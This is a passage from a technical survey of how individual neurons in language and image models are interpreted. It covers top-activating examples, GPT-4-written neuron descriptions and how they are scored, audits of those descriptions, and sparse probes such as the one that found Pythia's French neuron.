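The calculation shows how the third premise can fail, but not how often it does. Some of the most direct evidence comes from image models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a paper on automatically describing units in these models, took the most interpretable units and sampled images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of their activations. The descriptions usually fitted the top 0.1 per cent well. In the top 1 and 5 per cent, many images showed quite different things, only slightly related to the description.

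Part of this drift is arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges. If one image in 1,000 contains a lighthouse, lighthouses can appear in at most a tenth of the images in the top 1 per cent, even if the unit detects them perfectly. Descriptions of colours, which are common in images, stayed more accurate than descriptions of more complex things. The drift therefore does not prove that a unit has a second meaning, but the description alone still leaves most of the unit's fairly strong activations unexplained.

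*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also studied image models, and divided each unit's activations into several ranges. Of 128 units inspected by hand, about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas, which looked only at the highest activations, put the figure at 31 per cent. The two figures come from different experiments, and some of the increase is automatic because examining more ranges gives more chances to find an unrelated concept. About 15 per cent of the units responded to related concepts at every level of activation, so reading only their top examples would have done little harm.

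In language models, a unit's highest activations may not include the best examples of its main topic. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied a unit that they associate mainly with science and technology news in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model. Articles near the middle of the unit's activation range for this topic were about microprocessors and other core technology. Those at the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and those at the lower end touched on sport and world affairs. Someone who read only the top examples might have guessed that the unit responded to technology companies.

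Haider and colleagues found that different topics often occupied different ranges of the same unit's values. This was also true in GPT-2, though the topics overlapped a good deal in its early layers. Their units are again coordinates of hidden states, whose values on a given topic form a roughly symmetrical bell curve. GELU removes nearly all of the negative range, so MLP neuron activations can hardly form the same curve, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to them.

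For some neurons, weak activations may be noise, and the strong ones may show what the neuron is for. In the example with three patterns, the model might ignore activations of 1 and depend on those of 10. A list of inputs can't show whether it does, because that depends on the neuron's outputs.

### Remedies and what they leave open

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora. When they compared a coordinate's ten highest values in two corpora, the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In all other cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one corpus and missed the coordinate's meaning in the other, so each corpus needs its own list.

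This weakens a defence that Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights closely match the vector of a particular token, such as "only" or "number", and found each neuron's top 20 prompts among 10,000 from the Pile. They argue that their results may escape the illusion because neurons of this kind are more likely to behave consistently and because the Pile is a mixture of many smaller datasets. Of the 50 sets of top prompts they examined, all drew on at least two of these datasets and 46 drew on three or more.

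That spread reduces the risk that the interpretation reflects a pattern found in only one type of document. It does not rule out rare triggers, which 10,000 prompts could easily miss, or other meanings at lower activations, which Neo and colleagues say they did not study. More generally, testing on another corpus can refute an interpretation but cannot prove it, because counterexamples may be missing from every corpus the researcher has tried.

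Samples from the whole range address the third premise, but the results depend heavily on how the researcher draws them. In the example with three patterns, a random sample of 20 tokens from all those that activate the neuron would contain about 19 examples of C, one of B and almost certainly none of A. It is better to divide the range into bands and take 20 examples from each, which would reveal all three patterns if A is in the corpus. The researcher then has three lists to interpret instead of one, and is just as likely as before to see patterns that are not there.

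A per-token average is the neuron's mean activation over every occurrence of a given token, including those where it activates weakly. Gurnee and colleagues used these averages to check neurons that activated on the names of particular kinds of athletes. Most responded to words about a sport in general, while the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. However, averaging removes the context. If a neuron's activation is 5 on "factors" after "prime" and zero on "factors" elsewhere, and one "factors" in 50 follows "prime", its average for "factors" is only 0.1. The averages could easily hide everything of interest about a neuron that detects phrases, such as 70M.L1.N111.

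Another approach is to group the inputs that activate a neuron by similarity and interpret each group separately. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists this among recent improvements to automatic descriptions and credits it to Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Grouping keeps a researcher from forcing one label onto a mixed list of inputs, but it covers only the inputs on that list. Someone also has to decide whether the groups are related. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" rather than polysemantic if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives and spoons, but they admit that the distinction is subjective.

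Very rare triggers are the hardest to rule out. Gurnee and colleagues warn that even when a neuron seems to respond only to French text, random samples and per-token averages are unlikely to reveal a sufficiently rare exception. To find one, they suggest returning to top examples, this time in collections of text that should contain hardly any French.

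## Written descriptions of neurons and how they are scored

Reading top examples by hand is slow. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues report that an expert needed about 3.6 minutes to describe one neuron. At that rate, one person would need more than 18,000 hours to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the descriptions instead. They also proposed an automatic scoring method that most later projects have adopted or tried to improve.

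### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure uses GPT-4 twice for each neuron:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of these texts with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. Give GPT-4 the description and a text without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
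4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the description's score.

The prediction for a token is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives each number. If GPT-4 gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the predicted activation is 6. The correlation between the predicted and true activations is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

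The score depends heavily on which texts are used in steps 3 and 4. Most neurons activate rarely, so a handful of random texts may contain no activations to predict. The usual score therefore comes from ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, of which over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI says that most of the well-described neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

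A low score does not show which step failed. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or it may have predicted badly from a good description. There may also be no short description, because the neuron responds to many unrelated things or to something people have no word for.

The published activations also contain a small error. OpenAI ran the models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original, according to the notes to its code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

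Correlation treats all prediction errors alike, whether or not they matter to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second score. They replace the neuron's activations with GPT-4's predictions and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using a distance that is zero when the probabilities stay the same. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the predictions:

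ablation score = 1 − (distance with predictions) / (distance with average)

If the predictions change the probabilities by 0.001 and the average changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.75. A description that does no better than the average scores 0. This score takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

They also tried the loop on directions instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to better fit GPT-4's predictions, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is uneven because only the directions were optimized for the score.

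### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the best-scoring descriptions, drawn at random from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8.

Their observational test treats a description as the claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every string of text that fits the description, and on no others. To check the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one in a sentence. To check the second half, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted. They also went through the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the rest.

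Huang and colleagues define precision as the share of strings fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall as the share of activating strings that fit the description. They treat the description as the prediction and the neuron's activations as the correct answers, as Foote and colleagues do when testing their graphs. Researchers who treat a neuron as a detector for some labelled property use the terms the other way round, so their precision is the share of activating inputs that have the property, which Huang and colleagues would call recall.

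The 300 descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. More than a third of the strings that fit a neuron's description did not activate it, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions still contain information about their neurons, since F1 fell to 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons.

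The test counts any activation above zero, however weak, even though GPT-4 had seen only top examples. This strictness may explain some of the low recall, but it cannot explain the low precision, because a neuron whose activation on "Thursday" is zero or less does not respond to it even weakly.

A description's score from GPT-4 also did not predict its F1 (the correlation was −0.1). However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range is bound to weaken the correlation.

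Huang and colleagues explain with a simple calculation how a poor description can score so well. Take a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the strings it covers, so its precision is 0.5. But the score will reveal the error only if "2001" occurs in one of the ten texts. If 0.1 per cent of texts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

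1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent. The description therefore has a good chance of a perfect score. It would take about 690 random texts to make the odds of catching the error even. The calculation assumes that the five top examples do not mention 2001 either, which is optimistic for years, since texts often mention several. For most other kinds of counterexample the assumption is reasonable.

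The wording of descriptions can also be ambiguous. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and many have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. Foote and colleagues' graphs are a step in that direction, though they work poorly in later layers.

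### Swapping activations between inputs

A neuron can track one concept while the model uses the neuron for something else. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help to count sentences, but a description based on inputs would be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues' intervention test is meant to detect whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its description. It needs a task that the model solves perfectly and whose answer depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". The researchers run the model on this prompt but replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year, or at least not on its own.

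They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way, so they swapped groups of neurons that shared a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The tasks included converting miles, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital city. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by the score of a description that mentioned the concept, by how selectively they activated on the relevant tokens, and at random. For each ranking, they swapped the top 1 per cent, then the top 6 per cent, and so on up to all of them.

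On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by description were about as effective as random groups. Number neurons chosen this way did better than random groups, but much worse than groups chosen by activation. In the first layer, swapping the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the concept produced 80 per cent of the effect of swapping them all.

The failure with single neurons is more of a problem for the neuron as a unit than for the descriptions, since even a perfect description would not have made any neuron more influential. The result for groups does count against the descriptions, because better groups existed. But the ranking by activation had an advantage, because it used the neurons' activations on the test inputs.

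### Fine-tuned describers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model with gated neurons. They wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. For example, one neuron's highest activations came from phrases such as "the east coast", and its most negative came from mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

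Their main improvement was to generate 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and keep the highest-scoring one. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They also marked the strongly activating tokens with brackets, which worked better than listing every token with a number. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions of 2,000 neurons, so that it needed fewer attempts to produce a good one.

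Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations. The whole process cost about five cents per neuron.

On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those of a human expert scored 0.55. The expert, who was one of the researchers, could see the scores and revise, but made only about three attempts per neuron, while the program made 25. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores depended heavily on the model that made the predictions. Comparing the 0.61 here with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL therefore does not measure how much the descriptions have improved,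 and the two scores also come from different models and text.

Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned predictor may learn links between descriptions and activations that no human reader would make. Their scoring texts also consisted of 20 top examples and only five random ones, so Huang and colleagues' calculation applies to these texts unchanged. They found neurons described as "bible" that activated on text unrelated to the Bible.

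### Outputs and multiple meanings

A neuron's output weights show which tokens it promotes, information that its top examples lack. If the neuron for full stops promotes capitalized words, its function is probably not to count sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) add lists of promoted tokens to the top examples before asking a language model for a description. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) report in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that combining the two works better than using either alone.

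Polysemantic neurons need more than one description, because a single phrase for several unrelated meanings will either leave some out or become too vague to test. Feldhus and Kopf point out that most methods still assign only one description to each neuron. Kopf and colleagues (2025) instead describe neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B in several parts, one for each pattern they find among the activating texts. It is important to test each part separately, because adding parts can only raise a description's recall. More strings will fit at least one part, so a long list of loosely related guesses could look more complete than a short accurate description.

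### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy and colleagues look for the parts in the weights, without running the model on any text. Their method, ROTATE, starts with the dot products of a neuron's weight vector w and all the vocabulary vectors. If the neuron stands for one clear concept, a few tokens should have extreme values and the rest should be near zero, which gives the distribution high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, the median neuron that an earlier study had tied to a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90 and 95 per cent, respectively, of random neurons from the same layers.

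For other neurons, the method searches for a nearby vector v of the same length whose dot products have higher kurtosis. It minimizes

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)

where the cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term favours vectors that single out a few tokens, the second keeps v close to the neuron, and λ sets the balance. Once it has found a vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the program hides the tokens that stood out and searches again. It finds 50 channels per weight vector in this way. Without hiding tokens, it kept finding the same channel.

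One can test a channel's effect by removing it from the neuron and measuring how the activation changes. If w = (3, 4) and one channel is (1, 0), removing it leaves (0, 4). The dot product with an input (1, 0) falls from 3 to 0, while the dot product with (0, 1) stays at 4. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on it close to zero, and removing a channel that did not match left the activation nearly unchanged. The near-complete loss shows that one channel often accounts for most of the response. Some difference between the two cases was expected, because the channel that best matches an input usually contributes most to the activation.

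It is less clear that the channels' tokens are related to the neuron. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1 per cent of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that channels reveal tokens the neuron's own list would never show. But unrelated tokens would also rank near the middle. Repeated searches from different random starting points did find very similar channels, so the channels are at least not accidents of a single search.

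For the input side, a language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the texts that fitted. Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. The baseline's high pass rate suggests that the test is easy to pass.

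Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with Transluce's. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the new descriptions won 63 to 69 per cent of the comparisons. One would expect Transluce's descriptions to be weakest on these texts, because they are based on the highest activations. Against descriptions based on both top examples and lists of tokens, the new ones roughly tied on the top 100 texts and won more clearly on lower-ranked texts.

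Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it illustrates what the channels add. It has positive activations on technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, and negative ones on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The two sets of input weights contain separate channels for the two cases:

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gate channel | "negative", "Negative" | "until", "Until" |
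| Value of the other input term | 1.76 | −2.25 |
| Activation | 2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens promoted | "negative", "positive", dashes, closing symbols in code | "wasn't", "didn't", "until", "hasta", "waiting" |

When the activation is negative, the neuron promotes tokens that its output weights suppress when it is positive. A single description would have to cover both effects, and one written from the highest activations alone would miss the effect of negative activations. The researchers worked through this example by hand rather than measuring it, and they did not test whether the model relies on the neuron for either effect.

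The method finds only what aligns with the vocabulary, so it would miss a neuron that tracks a token's position in the text or adjusts the model's confidence. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it also applies to neurons without gates, but they tested it only on the two gated models, both larger than those in most single-neuron studies.

### Testing the scores themselves

The same description can score well by one method and badly by another. EleutherAI discusses a sparse autoencoder unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and points out that the description "the word 'stop'" can do well in simulation scoring although it is too broad. The same problem arises with neurons. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 XL and with first noticing that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad.

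To see how much the choice of score matters, suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "stop" after "don't" and zero everywhere else. One "stop" in ten follows "don't". The neuron's description is "the word 'stop'", and the model that predicts activations applies it perfectly.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation on top examples and five random texts without "stop" | 1.00 |
| Correlation on a large sample of ordinary text | 0.32 |
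| Precision, as Huang and colleagues define it | 0.10 |
| Recall, as Huang and colleagues define it | 1.00 |
| Probability that a text with "stop" activates the neuron more than one without (ties count half) | 0.55 |
| Significance test on 40 texts with "stop" and 40 without, as Avrahamy and colleagues use | Pass |

The description passes the significance test because four texts with an activation of 10 are enough to raise the average of the first set clearly above zero. The probability in the fifth row, known as AUROC, is close to the 0.5 that a useless description would get. Feldhus and Kopf list AUROC among the newer measures. Precision and AUROC reveal the error because they require texts that fit the description but may not activate the neuron, and top examples contain very few of those.

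Another check uses units whose meaning is known in advance. Atkinson and Feucht report that Singh and colleagues (2023) built artificial units, each measuring how close a text was to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". Their automatic descriptions recovered 88 per cent of the phrases, and about 67 per cent when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts the method could draw on. The texts came from the same dataset as the phrases, which may have made the task easier. Each unit had exactly one meaning, so the result applies best to monosemantic neurons.

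Real neurons have no known correct description, so a score needs a baseline. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder units from randomly initialized models often scored about as well as those from trained ones, so a high score alone is not enough. Feldhus and Kopf raise the related concern that the model predicting the activations is itself opaque, and that a high score may reflect its skill at guessing patterns more than the quality of the description. A researcher could check for this by having the same model predict activations from another neuron's description, or from no description, and seeing how far the score falls.

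## Starting from a property and searching for its neuron

When researchers use top examples or written descriptions, they start with a neuron and look for its meaning. They can also start with a property, such as being in French, label passages by whether they have it, and look for the neuron whose activations best predict the labels.

### The sparse probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. If a probe can use a whole layer, high accuracy shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons:

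score = b + c₁h₁ + … + cₖhₖ

The h's are the activations of the chosen neurons, and training determines the numbers b, c₁, …, cₖ. The probe turns the score into a probability and predicts that the property is present if the score is positive. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. If b = −3 and c₁ = 2, it predicts "French" whenever the activation is above 1.5.

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for over 100 properties on seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a speech, the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person named in the text.

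Testing every neuron separately is easy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons, which form about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. Most methods therefore rank the neurons one by one and give the probe the top k. The simplest ranking takes a neuron's average activation on text with the property and subtracts its average on text without it. A neuron that averages 2.1 on French and 0.1 on everything else gets a score of 2.

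This score does not account for how much the activations vary. A neuron that is always at 0.5 on French and zero elsewhere would be a perfect detector but would rank below a noisy neuron that averages 3 on French and 1 elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues compared the mean difference with slower methods, including an exact search that can prove no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. The table gives the average F1 score on new text, using the best layer for each model and property.

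| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest coefficients in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference finds a single neuron as well as any other method, and it takes a fraction of a second. But the comparison favoured it, because Gurnee and colleagues saved time by first using the mean difference to cut each layer to 1,024 candidates, and to only 50 for the exact search. The other methods could not have found a good neuron that the mean difference had ranked very low.

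### Broader or narrower than the label

When a probe does only moderately well, its errors show how the neuron differs from the label. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that the probe flags.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 French tokens and 1,000 tokens in other languages. A neuron for all Romance languages might activate on every French token and 500 of the others, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. A neuron for French nouns might activate on 200 of the French tokens and nothing else, which gives a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 1. High recall with low precision suggests the neuron is broader than the label, while low recall with high precision suggests it is narrower.

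Gurnee and colleagues found both cases in Pythia-6.9B. A neuron in layer 8 activated on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some participles that modify nouns. A neuron in layer 9 had high precision but low recall for verbs in general. It activated on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

Low precision can also mean that the neuron is polysemantic. The neurons for compound words, such as 70M.L1.N111, all had higher recall than precision. A researcher has to read the false positives to tell a broad neuron from a polysemantic one.

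A property that one neuron predicts badly and several predict well is also hard to interpret. The model may have spread the property over neurons that each respond to many things, as Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security". Or the label may combine several simpler properties. A model could have one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on, but none for athletes. Then only one of these neurons should activate on any given athlete, which is easy to check. The check does not work for a label such as "living female footballer", because neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer" would all activate together.

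Larger models do not always have a better neuron for a given label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The larger model would represent more detail, but its best single neuron for "all capitals" would have lower recall.

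For some properties, no small set of neurons worked well. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, but sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 per cent. They suspect that even this probe detected words the model had given a low probability, rather than falsehood.

### The French neuron

To find neurons for languages, Gurnee and colleagues used about 28,000 passages from the European Parliament in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained single-neuron probes to separate each language from the other eight. In Pythia-70M, they found a neuron for French this way.

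Average activation over a passage cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, since both will have a higher average on French text. The researchers therefore recorded the neuron's activation on every token and compared the distribution for tokens in French text with that for all other tokens. The neuron activated on French text and almost nowhere else. The exceptions were mostly French names and other words closely associated with France that appeared in text in other languages.

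A context neuron is one that responds to a property of the whole passage. A model may use such neurons to distinguish between identical tokens. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", for example, but one neuron in Pythia-1B activates on it only in code written in Go.

They then fixed the French neuron at zero and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The loss on French passages rose by 8 per cent on average, while the loss on other languages hardly changed. This is a large effect for one of about 12,000 neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. A neuron can therefore be just as easy to find in a larger model but matter much less to that model's predictions.

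The evidence that this neuron tracks French is unusually good, because the probe, the token-by-token activations and the ablation all agree. Gurnee and colleagues still do not claim to have proved it monosemantic. All the passages they used to find the neuron were parliamentary speeches, so the probe could also have selected a neuron that responds only to formal French.

### What the other examples leave out

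A probe can only rule out alternatives that occur in its labelled data. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted whether a token belonged to the title of a scientific paper, with an F1 score above 0.95. But when they counted its activations on ordinary papers, fewer than half were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

The score missed this because the examples without the property were mostly random tokens, and few random tokens come from headings. Suppose a million tokens of scientific papers include 1,000 from titles and 2,000 from section headings, and the neuron activates on all 3,000. A researcher tests it on the 1,000 title tokens and 3,000 random other tokens. Only about six of the random tokens will come from headings:

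| | Test set | All the text |
|---|---|---|
| Title tokens that activate the neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other tokens that activate the neuron | 6 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The remedy is to include plenty of headings among the examples without the property, but the researcher has to think of them first.

The athlete neurons, which turned out to respond to sports in general, show a different gap in the data. Gurnee and colleagues took the names of players in five sports from Wikidata, found passages that mentioned them, and trained probes on the surnames. To predict "basketball player", a probe only had to separate the surnames of basketball players from those of other athletes. A neuron that responds to basketball in general can do this well, and the data contained no labelled examples of words like "rebound" that would have revealed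 the difference. The ice hockey neuron may have separated hockey players from other athletes by responding to Canada, since many of the players are Canadian.

Adding random words would not have been enough, as Gurnee and colleagues illustrate with a probe for politicians. A probe trained only on names cannot distinguish politicians from politics in general. If the other examples are random tokens, it cannot distinguish politicians from other people, since few random tokens are names. The dataset therefore needs both the names of other people and political words that are not names.

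### Good classifiers and good rankings

Researchers had used probes to rank neurons well before this work. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed a supervised method for finding the neurons most relevant to a linguistic property. Using a similar approach, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while information about interjections was concentrated in fewer.

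Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to this approach. They studied the multilingual models M-BERT and XLM-R, and used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons, but both objections also apply to MLP neurons.

The first is that a probe can classify well even if it ranks neurons badly. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did using only the top k neurons. A high score could mean that the ranking was good, or that the classifier was good enough to succeed with almost any neurons.

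To separate the effects of the classifier and the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov combined two classifiers with several rankings, including random ones and reversed ones, which put the worst neurons first. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half, all the proper rankings beat random rankings, which beat all the reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. In some of these cases, a classifier that assumes bell-shaped distributions did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than a linear classifier did with its own best neurons, while in others the linear classifier had the same advantage.

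Memorization explains part of this. When Antverg and Belinkov gave words random labels, which can only be memorized, the bell-curve classifier was better at learning them. Its high accuracy on real properties is therefore weaker evidence that the coordinates represent those properties.

### Encoded and used

The second objection is that a model may encode a property without using it. A neuron could track the past tense perfectly as a by-product of some other computation, while nothing later in the model depends on the neuron's activation.

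Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the top-ranked coordinates and checking which word M-BERT predicted. Ideally, a change aimed at tense would turn "sleeps" into "slept" but not into a different verb. Setting coordinates to zero had very little effect. In most cases, zeroing 200 to 400 of the 768 did not change the output.

Moving the coordinates towards the values typical of the other label worked much better:

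new value = old value + α × (average for the new label − average for the old label)

where α is larger for coordinates near the top of the ranking. For grammatical gender in Spanish, they moved 50 coordinates in layer 2, chosen by mean difference. M-BERT then got 49 per cent of words wrong, and in 37 per cent of all cases it predicted the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates gave 1 per cent and 0 per cent.

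Different rankings worked best for prediction and for changing the output. The ranking from the bell-curve classifier gave the most accurate probes when they used only a few coordinates, but it was usually the weakest for interventions on M-BERT. Ranking by mean difference usually did worse than the other two in probing but best in interventions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

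The comparison of rankings has a weakness. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to its mean difference, so a ranking by mean difference selects the coordinates that will move furthest, which may explain some of that ranking's success. Regardless of this comparison, a classifier's accuracy cannot show what the rest of the model does with a neuron.

### How far sparse probes answer the objections

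Gurnee and colleagues designed their probes partly in response to Antverg and Belinkov. They argue that the exact search removes the confusion between classifier and ranking, because it finds the provably best neurons for the probe. They also argue that a probe with so few inputs has little capacity to memorize.

This answers the first objection well for single neurons. Every neuron gets the same classifier, a threshold, so any difference in score must come from the neurons. The answer is weaker for larger k. The search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and often reached its 60-second time limit before finishing, so it could have missed neurons that predict a property only in combination. A sparse probe also gains nothing from a neuron that duplicates one it already uses, so it may omit that neuron even if the model relies on both.

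Sparse probes do not answer the second objection, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing gives limited insight into causes. Their evidence that Pythia-70M uses the French neuron comes from setting it to zero. Other neurons predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons one at a time mostly had very little effect when the model had to state those facts. The model may have computed the fact elsewhere, or other neurons may have compensated for the missing one.

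Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) test the difference between encoding and use more directly in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They trained a probe on every neuron of Pythia-70M to distinguish German from English, and repeated this at many points during training. 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at one or more of these points, but most were good detectors only briefly, early in training.

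The researchers then ablated these neurons one at a time, replacing each activation with the neuron's average on English text. Most ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. The clear exception was neuron 669 in layer 3. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by over 10 per cent in the fully trained model.

This neuron had an F1 score of 0.9 for detecting German by the 13th saved copy of the model, yet ablating it in the 20th copy raised the loss by only 0.4 per cent. By the 100th copy, ablating it raised the loss by over 10 per cent. The neuron detected German well long before the model depended on it, and its probe score did not reflect that growing dependence.

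Some of the 229 neurons may not have been specific to German. The probes compared German only with English, so a neuron that responds to non-English text in general would also have passed. The model may also have used some of the neurons with no visible effect, if others carried the same information.

### Finding context neurons from the weights

A search that uses labelled data can find only neurons for properties that someone has thought to label. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found hundreds of context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small without choosing any properties in advance. The method needs only the model's weights and a single text.

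In the first layer, attention heads read the tokens' own vectors and positions, which no earlier layer has changed. The weights therefore determine how much each earlier token adds to a neuron's input, except for the softmax denominator, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 and depends on every token in the text. Gibson found that this denominator stays fairly stable for six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they read. Its value can therefore be measured on one "calibration text" and reused for others.

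The combined effect of the six heads on a neuron is then approximately a weighted sum over the earlier tokens:

input from context ≈ Σ (weight of the token's position) × (contribution of the token)

The position weights add up to 1. If "colour" contributes 6 to a neuron and its position has a weight of 0.01, it adds 0.06. A single word therefore has little effect, but the British spellings in a long text can add up to a strong signal.

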